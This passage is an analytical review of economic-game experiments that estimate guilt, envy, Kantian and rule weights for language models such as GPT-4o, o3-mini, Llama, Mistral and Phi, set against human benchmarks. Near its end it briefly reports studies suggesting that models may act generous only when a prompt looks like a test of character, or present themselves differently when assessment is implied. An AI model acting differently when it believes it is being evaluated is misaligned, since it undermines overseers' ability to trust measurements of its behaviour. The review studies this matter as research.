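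Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026) drop the assumption that players randomise independently in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*. They collected 201,600 one-shot decisions from six GPT-5 deployments in a standard set of two-by-two games. Their model, too, counts only each player's own payoffs. On average, it fitted play between AI systems better than logit QRE did. However, its most flexible version has four adjustable parameters in a two-by-two game, while the frequencies of the four outcomes contain only three independent numbers. A closer fit is therefore weak evidence that the theory is right.

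Ferraz and colleagues gave four open-weight models all 144 two-by-two games in which each player ranks the outcomes from 1 to 4. Without assuming equilibrium, they measured how each model's choices responded to its own expected payoff against an opponent who plays each move half the time. The three models that answered without reasoning were about twice as sensitive to this payoff as people were. In a separate fit, the estimated depth of reasoning was near level 1 for these three models and for people, and 2.07 for the reasoning model, GPT-OSS.

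These numbers measure behaviour, not how many steps a model reasons internally. Ferraz and colleagues looked for payoff information in the models' internal activity and could decode a model's own incentive but not its opponent's. A simple decoder can miss information that is present, but the result gives little reason to assume that these models work out an equilibrium.

The assumed belief about the opponent mattered here too. When Ferraz and colleagues defined GPT-OSS's incentive against an opponent equally likely to choose either action, the model's internal direction for that incentive did not reliably align with the one for its choice. The two directions did align in the early and middle layers when they assumed the opponent would choose as GPT-OSS did in that role.

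Abels and colleagues, by contrast, vary the partner's behaviour between scenarios and fit weights on the partner's payoff to models' play. Because these weights account for concern for the partner, their λ does not have to, although an error in the assumed expectations could still distort the weights.

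## How can a weight on rules be separated from a weight on outcomes?

In most games, concern for a partner leads to the same move as following a rule to cooperate. To separate the two, the researcher needs to include a term for the rule in the utility function and use menus in which that term changes while the payoffs stay the same.

### Bonuses, norms and universal rules

The simplest term is a rule weight, wᵣ, like the one in the seven-menu battery. It is a fixed bonus for complying with a rule stated in the prompt. A chooser with wᵣ = 3 will give up as many as 3 tokens to comply.

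Many norms are unstated and a matter of degree. In 2013 Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber measured them by asking people to rate how socially appropriate each action in a game was, and paying them if they gave the most common rating in their group. The payment encourages people to report the shared norm instead of their private opinion. The utility of an action is then x + γN, where x is the chooser's payoff, N is the action's rating between −1 and 1, and γ is how much the chooser cares about the norm.

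Suppose γ is $4 and a dictator has $10 to divide. If an equal split is rated 1 and keeping everything is rated −0.8, splitting is worth 5 + 4 = 9 and keeping everything is worth 10 − 3.2 = 6.8. If a new description of the game raises the rating of keeping everything to 0, that option is worth 10, so the dictator keeps everything. Because the ratings come from people who are not making the choice, the function can predict the effect of a wording in advance.

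In 2016, Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov used a separate task to measure differences in γ. Participants walked a figure across a screen past red lights. The instructions told them to wait at each light, although waiting cost them money and helped nobody. Those who waited longer also gave more in dictator games.

If a language model supplies both the ratings and the choices, its ratings may only reflect what it would choose. Ratings from people avoid this problem.

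### What if everyone did the same?

Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull proposed another kind of term in 2013, which values a strategy by what would happen if everyone used it:

U = (1 − κ) × (expected payoff) + κ × (payoff if the other player used the same strategy).

Only the first part, the chooser's expected payoff, depends on what the chooser expects the other player to do. The second part is the payoff the chooser would get if everyone used the same strategy, meaning a full plan that covers both roles in the game. If the weight on this second part, κ, is 0.1, a chooser gives up one unit of expected payoff when the second payoff would rise by more than nine units.

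*Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* (Van Leeuwen and Alger, 2023) uses a trust game to show how a weight on rules differs from concern for the other player. If the first player does not invest, both players get 30. If the first player invests, the second can return money, in which case both get R, or keep it, in which case the second gets 90 and the first gets 10.

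Take a chooser who would return money but expects others to keep it. Investing lowers its expected payoff from 30 to 10. But if everyone used its strategy, investing would raise the payoff in each role from 30 to R. If the chooser has no envy, investing therefore changes its utility, summed over the two roles, by

−20(1 − κ) + 2κ(R − 30).

With κ = 0.25, this is −5 when R is 50 and +5 when R is 70. The chooser starts to invest when R rises, even though it expects never to receive R. Guilt, altruism and reciprocity cannot explain this change because they depend only on outcomes that the chooser thinks possible.

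Dictator games cannot separate κ from ρ. In an earlier draft, van Leeuwen and Alger (2021) consider two players who are equally likely to be the dictator, where each token the dictator gives is multiplied by m. An altruist gives everything if ρ/(1 − ρ) is above 1/m, and a Kantian gives everything if κ is above 1/m. An altruist with a ρ of 0.2 and a Kantian with a κ of 0.25 therefore make the same choices at every multiplier, since both give everything when m is above 4.

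Even in a game with two movers, κ has no effect if the chooser expects the other player to act exactly as it would, because the two parts of the function are then equal. So the researcher has to know what the chooser expects.

### The same payoffs with and without a rule

A stated rule is easier to isolate. The researcher writes pairs of menus with identical payoffs, and a rule, such as keeping a promise, applies to only one menu in each pair.

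Suppose A pays the chooser 20 and the other player 10, while B pays them 17 and 12. A chooser with λ = 1 and a weight of 0.4 on the other player's payoff has log-odds of −3 + 0.8 = −2.2 for B, so it picks B 10 percent of the time. Now suppose the prompt also includes a promise from the chooser to the other player to pick B. If wᵣ is 3, the log-odds rise to 0.8 and the chooser picks B 69 percent of the time.

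The difference in log-odds is 3, which equals λwᵣ. The payoff terms cancel, so this holds even if the researcher has the wrong payoff function. Dividing by λ gives the rule weight wᵣ, but λ has to be estimated from other menus.

However, the extra sentence also mentions B, and that alone could make the model more likely to answer B. A placebo sentence can be used to measure this effect, such as one saying that a player in an earlier session promised to choose B. If the placebo raises the share of B answers from 10 to 18 percent, the wording accounts for about 0.7 of the shift in log-odds, and the rule weight is 2.3 instead of 3. Another test is to say that the chooser promised to pick A, which should make B less likely.

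A promise also changes what the other player expects, so the chooser may keep it only to avoid disappointing them. Christoph Vanberg tested this on people in 2008 by switching some partners after the promises had been made, so that some participants faced a person who had received a promise from somebody else. They honoured these promises less often than their own, although the recipients had no reason to expect less. Researchers can make the same comparison with a language model by changing only who made the promise in the prompt.

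As with labels such as "fair", repeating the pair with several different payoffs shows whether the promise adds a fixed bonus or raises the weight on the other player's payoff.

### Rules that a model never breaks

Let G be the utility gained by breaking a rule, not counting the rule weight wᵣ. The log-odds of complying are λ(wᵣ − G), so a chooser complies half the time when G equals wᵣ. Finding wᵣ requires raising G until compliance starts to fall.

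If compliance never falls, the choices give only a lower bound on the rule weight. Suppose a model complies in all 100 samples when G is 50 tokens. With 95 percent confidence, the probability of a violation is below 3 percent, so λ(wᵣ − 50) is at least 3.5. If λ = 1, the rule weight is at least 53.5 tokens, but these samples can't distinguish a weight of 60 tokens from one of 60 million.

No gain is large enough to justify breaking a strict prohibition, so the prohibition has no finite exchange rate with outcomes. A simpler model removes the forbidden options and fits weights to the choices among the rest. On any finite set of games, a large enough weight on the rule predicts the same choices as a strict prohibition.

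The researcher could offer ever larger gains, but a language model does not receive the money, and an offer of a million dollars may have little more effect than an offer of a thousand. The researcher could instead make the violation uncertain. If an option has a 1 percent chance of breaking the rule, a chooser with a finite weight loses only 0.01wᵣ by taking it, so a gain of 100 tokens is enough to test a weight of 10,000. A chooser with a strict prohibition refuses the option at any probability above zero. This method works only if the chooser treats a 1 percent risk as one hundredth of a violation, which the researcher can check by varying the probability on a rule that the model does sometimes break.

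### Estimates for people

Van Leeuwen and Alger estimated envy (α), guilt (β) and κ together. They had 136 people in Tilburg play six sequential prisoner's dilemmas, six trust games and six ultimatum games. Participants stated what they would do at every decision in both roles, and how often they expected others to make each choice. They earned money for their choices in one game and for the accuracy of their expectations in another.

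The main estimates cover the 112 people whose individual estimates all lay between −2 and 2. For this group as a whole, envy was 0.16, guilt 0.24 and κ 0.10. When van Leeuwen and Alger allowed for two types of people, κ was 0.10 in both, while guilt was 0.35 in one type and zero in the other. Adding reciprocity to the function left κ almost unchanged.

The estimates were more sensitive to assumptions about risk. The figures above assume that people are risk-neutral. When van Leeuwen and Alger instead used the logarithm of payoffs, which implies risk aversion, the function fitted better, κ doubled to 0.20 and guilt fell to −0.01. In the ultimatum game, an equal split is the safe offer as well as the fair one, so an offer made out of caution can look like guilt. The human benchmark for κ is therefore between 0.1 and 0.2, depending on the assumption about risk.

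### GPT-4o in the same games

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025) gave the same 18 games to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They ran 50 sessions at a sampling temperature of 1, with each game in a separate conversation. The model had to state its choices and expectations in at most 20 characters, which left no room for reasoning. They also tested two small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini.

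| Choice | People | GPT-4o | What GPT-4o expects of others | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates when moving first | 30% | 97% | 53% | 1% | 2% |
| Cooperates after cooperation | 31% | 98% | 67% | 1% | 1% |
| Cooperates after defection | 6% | 2% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Invests in the trust game | 44% | 97% | 59% | 0% | 1% |
| Returns money in the trust game | 33% | 95% | 64% | 0% | 0% |
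| Offers an equal split | 51% | 96% | 61% | 2% | 1% |
| Accepts an unequal split | 91% | 92% | 63% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4o cooperated almost regardless of the payoffs. After the other player had cooperated, it cooperated 90 to 100 percent of the time in all six prisoner's dilemmas, while the human rate ranged from 15 to 50 percent.

A cooperative player can reasonably expect others to be less cooperative, so the gap between GPT-4o's choices and its expectations need not be an inconsistency, as Lu and colleagues describe it. A better test is whether its choices make sense given what it expects, and in the trust game they do. In the first trust game, GPT-4o expected 60 percent of players to return money, so investing had an expected payoff of 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 38, compared with 30 for not investing. A selfish player with GPT-4o's average expectations would have invested in all six trust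 games, so GPT-4o's investments are not evidence of concern for others.

Lu and colleagues fitted the same function as van Leeuwen and Alger. Both papers report noise, which the table converts to precision per point of payoff.

| Parameter | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Envy α | 0.16 | 0.035 |
| Guilt β | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| Kantian weight κ | 0.10 | 0.054 |
| Precision λ | 0.14 | 0.57 |

GPT-4o's κ is small but statistically different from zero, with a standard error of 0.014. Lu and colleagues caution that all four numbers are pseudo-true values, meaning they are the best-fitting values for a function that may be wrong. They give the uniformity of GPT-4o's answers as one reason for this caution.

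The two reasoning models behaved like selfish players, but their choices also give only bounds. If κ is zero, their guilt must be below about 0.08, because they never returned cooperation, and their envy below about 0.07, because they accepted even the lowest offer. A small κ is also possible. Suppose a player makes no mistakes, has no envy or guilt, and expects what o3-mini expected. With any κ up to about 0.058, slightly above the estimate for GPT-4o, it would make the same choices as a selfish player in all 18 games. With a larger κ, it would start to cooperate after a defection in the first prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating lowers its own score by 5 points and raises the other player's by 75.

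### Two sets of numbers for one model

A companion essay by Chen, Hansen and Lu, *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, gives different estimates for GPT-4o: guilt of 0.67, envy of 0.18 and a κ indistinguishable from zero. It attributes them to the same study but does not explain the difference.

The envy estimate conflicts with the choices that Lu and colleagues published. In two of the ultimatum games, the responder is offered 20 or 15 out of 100, and refusing gives both players 10. With envy of 0.18 and no Kantian concern, accepting these offers is worth 9.2 and 2.4, less than the 10 from refusing, so GPT-4o should usually have refused both. It accepted them in 96 and 54 percent of sessions. The essay's estimates probably come from other data or a different version of the analysis, so the paper's figures are safer to use. The essay also reports similar behaviour in other frontier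 models, but o3-mini and o4-mini did nearly the opposite.

### Does a fixed rule fit better than κ?

Lu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may be following a fixed rule, "cooperate when possible", instead of considering what would happen if everyone acted as it does. Their published choice rates are enough for a rough test of this.

A Kantian concern alone cannot explain GPT-4o's behaviour. In one of the prisoner's dilemmas and two of the trust games, the players' total payoff is at least as high when the second mover exploits the first as when both cooperate. Returning cooperation costs the second mover money and would bring no benefit if everyone did it, so it cannot be the better choice at any κ below 1. GPT-4o still returned cooperation in 86 to 90 percent of cases in these three games, compared with 15 to 27 percent for people.

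A rule of always cooperating explains those choices but not the ones after a defection, when GPT-4o cooperated only 2 percent of the time. The rule could make an exception for players who have behaved badly. But GPT-4o usually accepted unequal offers in the ultimatum game, so the exception would have to exclude players who make such offers.

Guilt explains the same behaviour without a rule. Let R be the payoff to each player when both cooperate, T the payoff from exploiting a cooperator, and S the payoff of the player who is exploited. A second mover with no Kantian concern returns cooperation if

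β > (T − R)/(T − S).

This threshold is at most 0.57 in all twelve prisoner's dilemmas and trust games. A chooser with GPT-4o's fitted guilt of 0.61 would therefore cooperate in all of them and appear insensitive to payoffs, even though it takes them into account every time.

The 18 games contain 42 decisions. With an envy weight of 0.035, a guilt weight of 0.61 and κ set to zero, the utility function predicts GPT-4o's more frequent choice in all 42, given GPT-4o's average expectations. A rule of always cooperating predicts 36. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the utility function, because Lu and colleagues fitted its weights to these same choices.

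The exceptions are further evidence against a fixed rule. GPT-4o failed to return cooperation 12 percent of the time in the three games where the guilt threshold is 0.5 or higher, and about 1 percent of the time in the other nine. Random lapses from a fixed rule would be equally common in all twelve games.

Lu and colleagues also raised the stated value of a point from $0.50 to $5,000, and GPT-4o still returned cooperation in 97 percent of the prisoner's dilemmas. If it had been following a rule that it valued at a fixed sum of money, the larger stakes should have outweighed the rule. The result is consistent with the guilt function, which is linear and so favours the same options at any stakes. But a model that counted points and ignored their dollar value would also have kept cooperating.

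The evidence so far favours guilt over both κ and a fixed rule, but all of it comes from prompts that Lu and colleagues adapted for language models. When they gave GPT-4o the original instructions written for people, the result in one situation was very different.

| Chooser | Returns cooperation in the game with the highest guilt threshold | Cooperates after defection, all six dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
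| GPT-4o, adapted prompt | 90% | 2% |
| GPT-4o, human instructions | 100% | 95% |
| Guilt of 0.61, envy of 0.035 | Yes | No |
| Always cooperates | Yes | Yes |

With the human instructions, GPT-4o gave up 5 to 20 points to help a player who had just defected. To explain this through payoffs, the weight the model gives the other player when the model is behind (σ) must be above 0.25, but its choices under the adapted prompt imply a σ below about 0.06. Either a σ above 0.25 or a rule of always cooperating would lead the model to accept every ultimatum offer, but it refused the lowest offer in 46 percent of sessions.

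So neither account fits every choice under the human instructions, and no single set of payoff weights fits the choices under both prompts. The estimates of 0.035, 0.61 and 0.054 describe GPT-4o only under the adapted prompt.

New payoffs could separate guilt from a rule more clearly. Suppose both players get 30 if they cooperate and 20 if they defect. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator gets 15. With these payoffs, a chooser without a rule returns cooperation only if its guilt is above 0.8. A chooser with guilt of 0.61 values defecting against a cooperator at 90 − 0.61 × 75, or about 44, and cooperating at 30, so it defects. A chooser with a firm rule of returning cooperation still cooperates. Running this game with and without a stated agreement to cooperate would also show how much weight the model gives to an explicit rule.

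## What weights have been estimated for language models?

GPT-4o's guilt weight of 0.61 comes from 18 games with different payoffs, more than most published estimates use. The earliest studies recorded choices without fitting weights, and several later ones fitted more weights than their games could determine. If we replace those estimates with the ranges consistent with the choices, few exact numbers remain, but the ranges still show that the guilt weight is larger than the envy weight for most of the models.

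### Choices without weights

In the current version of their paper, Horton and colleagues gave six of the Charness–Rabin dictator menus to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 (70B) and DeepSeek. Llama 3 tended to choose the larger payoff for itself, while the other three tended to choose the larger total. Always choosing the larger total on these menus would imply a ρ above 0.2 and a σ above 0.07, and always choosing the larger payoff for itself would imply that both of a model's weights are below those values.

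These tendencies apply only when the models have no instructions about what to value. When Horton and colleagues added a sentence such as "You only care about the total payoff of both players", the models followed it almost perfectly.

The weights fitted in the paper describe people rather than the models. Horton and colleagues looked for the mixture of instructed agents whose combined choices best matched those of Charness and Rabin's subjects. For GPT-4o, the best mixture was 53 percent selfish agents, 37 percent total-maximising agents and 10 percent inequality-averse agents. In a set of two-stage games, the mixtures for the four models predicted people's choices with about half the squared error of uninstructed models (0.094 versus 0.182).

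Leng and Yuan (2023), in *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, came closer to estimating weights for the models themselves. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, four Llama models and two Mistral models on menus of two options. Every payoff was 0, 200, 400 or 600, giving 240 menus, and each model faced each one five times. They then used a linear regression to relate the models' choices to four motives: own payoff, the total, equality and getting further ahead of the other player.

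The regression records only which option each motive favours, not by how much. Suppose a model can take 600 and leave the other player nothing, or take 400 and leave the other player some amount. The regression treats this menu the same whether that amount is 400 or 600. Its coefficients are therefore not exchange rates, and we can't convert them into ρ and σ. The menus vary enough to determine both weights, so a logistic regression on the payoff differences could recover them from the same data.

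Most models had a self-interest coefficient below 1, which Leng and Yuan take as a sign that the models were not purely selfish. However, a selfish chooser that makes a mistake 20 percent of the time would have a coefficient of 0.6. Every model except Llama 2 (13B) also had a positive coefficient on the total payoff, which is better evidence of concern for others. The coefficient on getting ahead was close to zero in most models.

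### GPT in a sequential prisoner's dilemma

*Decoding GPT's hidden "rationality" of cooperation* (Bauer, Liebich and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. Each player gets 30 if both cooperate and 10 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 5 and the defector gets 50. Each model answered a single prompt 200 times, giving its choice in each position and what it expected a human partner to do. The human figures come from an earlier experiment with 96 people.

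| Chooser | Cooperates when moving first | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 24% | 65% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 93% | 68.5% |
| People | 56% | 47% | 16% |

The second mover's choices do not depend on expectations, so they bound the weights directly. Returning cooperation yields 30 for each player, while exploiting it is worth 50 − 45ρ to the second mover, who therefore cooperates if ρ is above 4/9. After a defection, cooperating is worth 5 + 45σ and defecting is worth 10, so the second mover cooperates if σ is above 1/9. Both models cooperated more often than not in both cases, which puts their typical ρ above 0.44 and their typical σ above 0.11. The two cooperation rates are not enough to estimate all three of ρ, σ and the precision λ.

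GPT-4's first moves also point to concern for the other player. It expected people to cooperate 65 percent of the time after a cooperative first move and 59 percent after a defection. Given those expectations, cooperating first would earn about 21 and defecting first about 34, so a selfish player would have defected.

Bauer and colleagues also tried to measure how rational the models were. They sorted the answers into eight groups by the choices made in the three positions. For each group, they picked the ρ and σ that made the largest number of first moves optimal, given the stated expectations. By this measure, the Charness–Rabin function explained 97 percent of GPT-4's answers, 84.5 percent of GPT-3.5's and 79.2 percent of people's. They concluded that GPT "hyper-rationally" maximises social welfare while also striving for self-preservation.

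The test is too easy to support that conclusion. The function explained 72.5 percent of randomly generated choices and expectations. The largest group, the 127 GPT-4 answers that cooperated in every position, would also have counted as rational with any expectations. Bauer and colleagues gave this group a ρ of 1 and a σ of 0.111, which make cooperating first worth at least 10 and defecting first at most 10, whatever the partner does. These values are also at the edges of the ranges that the choices and the fitting procedure allowed, so they are not estimates of a typical weight.

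The self-preservation claim is based on the models giving more weight to their own payoff when they are behind. People do this too, and it may have nothing to do with survival. *Can GPT Mimic Human Preferences?* (Bauer, Liebich and Kosfeld, 2025), a later version of the paper, omits both claims from its abstract. It finds that GPT-4 Turbo's choices are a poor substitute for human ones, because GPT-4 Turbo cooperates more than people do and expects too much cooperation. But it also reports that the choices fit a formal model of fairness and efficiency that describes most people.

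### Dictator offers from open-weight models

Cook and colleagues were the first of these groups to fit an explicit model of noisy choice to many language models' offers in the dictator game. Each language model made 120 offers in the main experiment. The table lists guilt, envy and precision, converted from the printed logarithms.

| Model | Guilt | Envy | Precision λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.59 | 2.29 | 4.0 |
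| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.17 | 3.30 | 2.7 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 1.81 | 1.66 | 3.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.53 | 2.09 | 3.4 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.32 | 1.75 | 3.4 |
| OLMo 2 | 3.68 | 1.10 | 2.7 |
| Phi 4 | 1.48 | 1.82 | 3.2 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 1.63 | 1.72 | 3.0 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 2.02 | 1.86 | 3.0 |

Because the price of giving was always 1, many other values fit the offers equally well. If we again assume that envy is not negative and that guilt is at most 1, Phi 4's guilt lies between 0.71 and 1, and its envy between 0 and 0.68.

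OLMo 2 is an exception because no values satisfy both assumptions. Under the fitted model, its offers become rarer more slowly as they rise above half of the pot than as they fall below it, so it often gave away more than it kept. If its guilt is at most 1, its envy must be negative, which means it puts a positive weight, between 0.25 and 0.5, on the payoff of someone who already has more.

Some newer experiments have the same limitation. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) draws the dictator's pot at random between 250 and 2,000 but keeps the price of giving at 1. Abels and colleagues avoid this problem by including menus with many different prices.

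### An ultimatum game and a foraging task

In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) used an ultimatum game to estimate both weights for Gemma 7B, a small Google model. The pots ranged from 2 to 10, and they repeated each configuration 100 times. They report an envy weight of 0.454, based on the lowest offer the model usually accepted, and a guilt weight of 0.542, based on its average offer.

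The envy estimate of 0.454 for Gemma conflicts with the model's behaviour. Corazzini and colleagues write that Gemma accepted any positive offer. A responder with envy α accepts an offer of *s* out of a pot *P* if *s* is at least α(*P* − 2*s*), so a model that accepts 1 out of 10 has an envy of at most 1/8. With an envy of 0.454, that offer would be worth 1 − 0.454 × 8 = −2.6, so Gemma should have refused it.

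The guilt estimate has a different problem, because a proposer may offer half only to avoid rejection. In the versions where Gemma played a named man or woman, it offered 46 to 48 percent on average. Offers this close to half imply a guilt of about 0.5 or more if Gemma treated any offer as certain to be accepted, but they are compatible with zero guilt if it was trying to avoid rejection.

Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, estimated a social weight in a foraging task. They created 800 agents by giving Llama 3.3 (70B) risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking personas. Agents foraged along a line of nine locations, where going further brought a larger reward and a higher risk of being caught by a predator. In the paired rounds, each agent chose a location, the pair foraged at the midpoint, and both received the same outcome.

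The average weight on the partner was 0.21, compared with 0.34 for 764 people in the same task, and 42 percent of the agents had a weight of zero or less. This weight is not comparable to ρ or σ, because both partners always receive the same payoff and shifting weight from one partner's payoff to the other's changes nothing. The fitted weight presumably reflects how far an agent accommodates its partner's attitude to risk. The personas may have lowered it, because each one states an intention to seek or avoid risk.

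### The estimates on one scale

We can include GPT-3.5's budget choices in the comparison by using the fitted CES function to calculate how much of its own payoff the model would give up for the other person at a particular split. This amount implies a local value of ρ or σ. The value is 0.57 when GPT-3.5 has twice as much as the other person and 0.41 when it has half as much. For the Americans who did the same task, the values are 0.37 and 0.19. The gap in this social task is large, although Chen and colleagues later described GPT's preference parameters as only slightly different from people's.

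In the table, ρ is guilt, and σ is envy with its sign reversed. The ranges for the dictator offers use the two assumptions above and do not include sampling error.

| Model | Source | ρ (ahead) | σ (behind) | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Chen and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.41 | Point estimates, at splits of 2 to 1 |
| GPT-3.5 | Bauer and colleagues | above 0.44 | above 0.11 | Bounds |
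| GPT-4 | Bauer and colleagues | above 0.44 | above 0.11 | Bounds |
| GPT-4o | Lu and colleagues | 0.61 | −0.04 | Point estimates |
| o3-mini, o4-mini | Lu and colleagues | below 0.08 | above −0.07 | Bounds, if there is no Kantian concern |
| Gemma 7B | Corazzini and colleagues | about 0.5 or more | above −0.13 | Bounds, if it fears no rejection |
| Gemma 3 | Cook and colleagues | at most 0.5 | unknown | Bound |
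| Llama 4 Scout | Cook and colleagues | 0.87 to 1 | −0.17 to 0 | Bounds |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Cook and colleagues | 0 to 0.46 | −5.3 to 0 | Bounds, if guilt is not negative |
| Mistral v0.3 | Cook and colleagues | 0.80 to 1 | −0.32 to 0 | Bounds |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | Cook and colleagues | 0.70 to 1 | −0.76 to 0 | Bounds |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Cook and colleagues | 0.90 to 1 | −0.12 to 0 | Bounds |
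| OLMo 2 | Cook and colleagues | 0.5 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.5 | Bounds, allowing negative envy |
| Phi 4 | Cook and colleagues | 0.71 to 1 | −0.68 to 0 | Bounds |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | Cook and colleagues | 0.75 to 1 | −0.48 to 0 | Bounds |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | Cook and colleagues | 0.82 to 1 | −0.27 to 0 | Bounds |
| Llama 3.3 (70B), personas | Okada and colleagues | 0.21 | 0.21 | Point estimate of a single weight, on another scale |

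The range for Llama 4 Scout is the least reliable, since its published guilt estimate has a standard error of 0.88 on the logarithmic scale. None of the models in the table is newer than mid-2025, so these numbers are weak evidence about current models.

### Guilt above envy

Guilt exceeds envy whenever ρ + σ is positive. This holds for GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and eight of the nine models with fitted dictator offers. It also holds for Gemma 7B if the risk of rejection did not affect its offers. In the values that Cook and colleagues printed, guilt is larger for only five of their nine models. Under the assumptions above, however, it is larger at every combination of values that fits those eight models' offers. The choices of Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3 and the two small OpenAI reasoning models do not show whether guilt or envy is larger.

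Corazzini and colleagues describe this as a reversal of the human pattern. They compare Gemma with Fehr and Schmidt's values for people, which are 0.6 to 1.0 for envy and 0.2 to 0.3 for guilt. But guilt also exceeds envy in the average weights that Charness and Rabin, Bruhin and colleagues, and van Leeuwen and Alger estimated for people. Many of the models do have an unusually high ρ. Most are above 0.5, while the human averages in those three studies lie between 0.24 and 0.42.

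The choice of games contributes to the pattern, because an equal split in a dictator game implies a guilt weight of at least 0.5 but reveals little about envy.

### Recognising a famous experiment

A model trained on text about these games may answer from memory. Cook and colleagues found that the models' written reasoning cited the academic literature, sometimes for the wrong game. In their version of the dictator game, the other player can reject an offer, but the dictator then keeps the whole pot. The dictator therefore has no selfish reason to make an acceptable offer. Yet Phi 4 justified offering 40 percent by writing that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted", which matters only in the ultimatum game. Gemma 3 made the same mistake when it justified a minimal offer by predicting that the other player would prefer something to nothing.

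If that reasoning drove the choices, Phi 4 chose its offer strategically for a different game, and the fitted function attributes that offer to guilt. A written justification may not reveal what produced an answer, so the examples show that this confusion occurs but not how often it determines the offer.

However, having an experiment in their training data does not make models copy its published results. Horton and colleagues are almost certain that the models were trained on Charness and Rabin's experiment, yet the uninstructed models chose very differently from the people in it. They tested for memorisation more directly in another experiment, which asked whether a shop may raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. They translated the question into ten languages and had GPT-4 write ten versions with other goods, places or events, and ten more meant to reverse the result. Agents with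 right-wing personas still tended to judge price rises fairer, with small differences in the translated versions.

### A habit of equal splits

A model could also have a habit of answering "half" to any question about dividing money. Cook and colleagues' pie game provides a partial check. One player divides a pot into two parts and the other chooses which part to take, so even a selfish player should divide it equally. All eight models tested on this game offered about half. Gemma 3 offered nothing in the dictator game, so it had no such habit. OLMo 2 and Phi 4 offered about half in both games, which either the habit or strong guilt would produce.

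Changing the price of giving separates the two explanations. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a dictator prompt in which the model has $100 and the other player receives $4 for each dollar given. A model that dislikes inequality in both directions should give $20, which leaves both players with $80. A model that gives half out of habit would give $50, leaving itself with $50 and the other player with $200. A model that cares only about the players' combined payoff would give everything.

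### Training towards approved answers

Developers train language models on human judgements of which answers are better, and people may prefer answers that sound fair. Cook and colleagues cite a study by Salecha and colleagues in which GPT-4 described itself as more extroverted and emotionally stable when the context suggested someone was assessing its personality. A dictator game may have a similar effect because it looks like a test of generosity.

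Training models to align with human preferences may make particular models more generous, but it doesn't always. In Leng and Yuan's experiments, the more capable GPT and Mistral models were less self-interested than the weaker ones, and Leng and Yuan suggest this may be due to better alignment with human preferences. But the more capable Llama models were more self-interested. The small OpenAI reasoning models in the table also went through such training, and they almost never gave anything up.

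Even where training explains a model's generous choices, the model may still have a real preference for giving. Training could have given it a stable weight on other people's payoffs, or it could have taught the model to give generous answers only when a question looks like a test of character. Both would produce the same offers in a standard dictator game, but they should produce different choices when the same payoffs appear in a task that doesn't look like a test, such as a routine purchasing decision. Giving a model the same menus before and after this stage of training would show how much of the weight the training added.

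## Do the estimated weights predict choices in other games and wordings?

A fitted weight summarises the choices used to estimate it. Before treating the weight as a lasting tendency of a language model, a researcher should test whether it predicts other choices, such as those from menus left out of the fit, from a different game, or from the same game worded differently. The researcher can also give the model a known preference, through instructions or training, and check whether the estimates recover it.

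### What to hold out

The simplest test is to set aside a random quarter of the menus, fit the weights to the rest and score the predictions for the missing quarter. This detects overfitting to noise, but it can miss weights that the menus do not determine. In the ordinary dictator game, for example, different combinations of guilt, envy and precision fit the same offers and also make the same predictions for a pot that the researcher left out. Their predictions differ only when the price of giving changes, so leaving out all the menus at one price is a harder test than leaving out random menus.

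Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, make a similar argument about prompts. An instruction to offer between $6 and $9 might reproduce people's offers in a $20 dictator game, but it makes no sense when there is only $5 to divide. An instruction to be self-interested but fair applies to both games. They want GPT-4o to predict human choices and are not measuring its own preferences, but weights fitted to one game could also fail to predict choices in another.

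Manning and Horton tested this with a game in which two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they request. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. They wrote prompts that describe different depths of reasoning, then found the mixture that best matched the choices of 108 people. They measured the error by the KL divergence, which is zero when predicted and actual shares agree. The error was 2.7 for GPT-4o without such prompts and 0.3 for the mixture. On two versions of the game with different payoffs, which were not used in the fit, the error fell from 0.93 to 0.15 and from 0.95 to 0.28. A mixture of prompts that each named one number to pick matched the original choices perfectly, but it did worse than uninstructed GPT-4o on both new versions.

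Testing predictions in two or three hand-picked games doesn't show how well they would do in others. Manning and Horton therefore defined a population of 883,320 games in advance, drew 1,500 at random and collected choices from 4,249 people in 1,490 of them. On average, their mixture gave the observed choices 1.54 times as much probability as uninstructed GPT-4o did and 1.38 times as much as a Nash equilibrium did, but only 1.22 times as much as a guess that treats every move as equally likely. Uninstructed GPT-4o was an easy baseline to beat, because it did worse than that guess.

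Because the games were a random sample, the confidence intervals apply to the average over the whole population of games. A researcher could test fitted weights in the same way, by defining a range of payoffs and rules, estimating the weights on some of the games, and testing them on a random draw from the rest. Manning and Horton took a step in this direction by writing numerical weights into prompts and tuning them on Charness and Rabin's allocation games. They report substantially better predictions for new human participants.

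### Fifteen choice tests and three games

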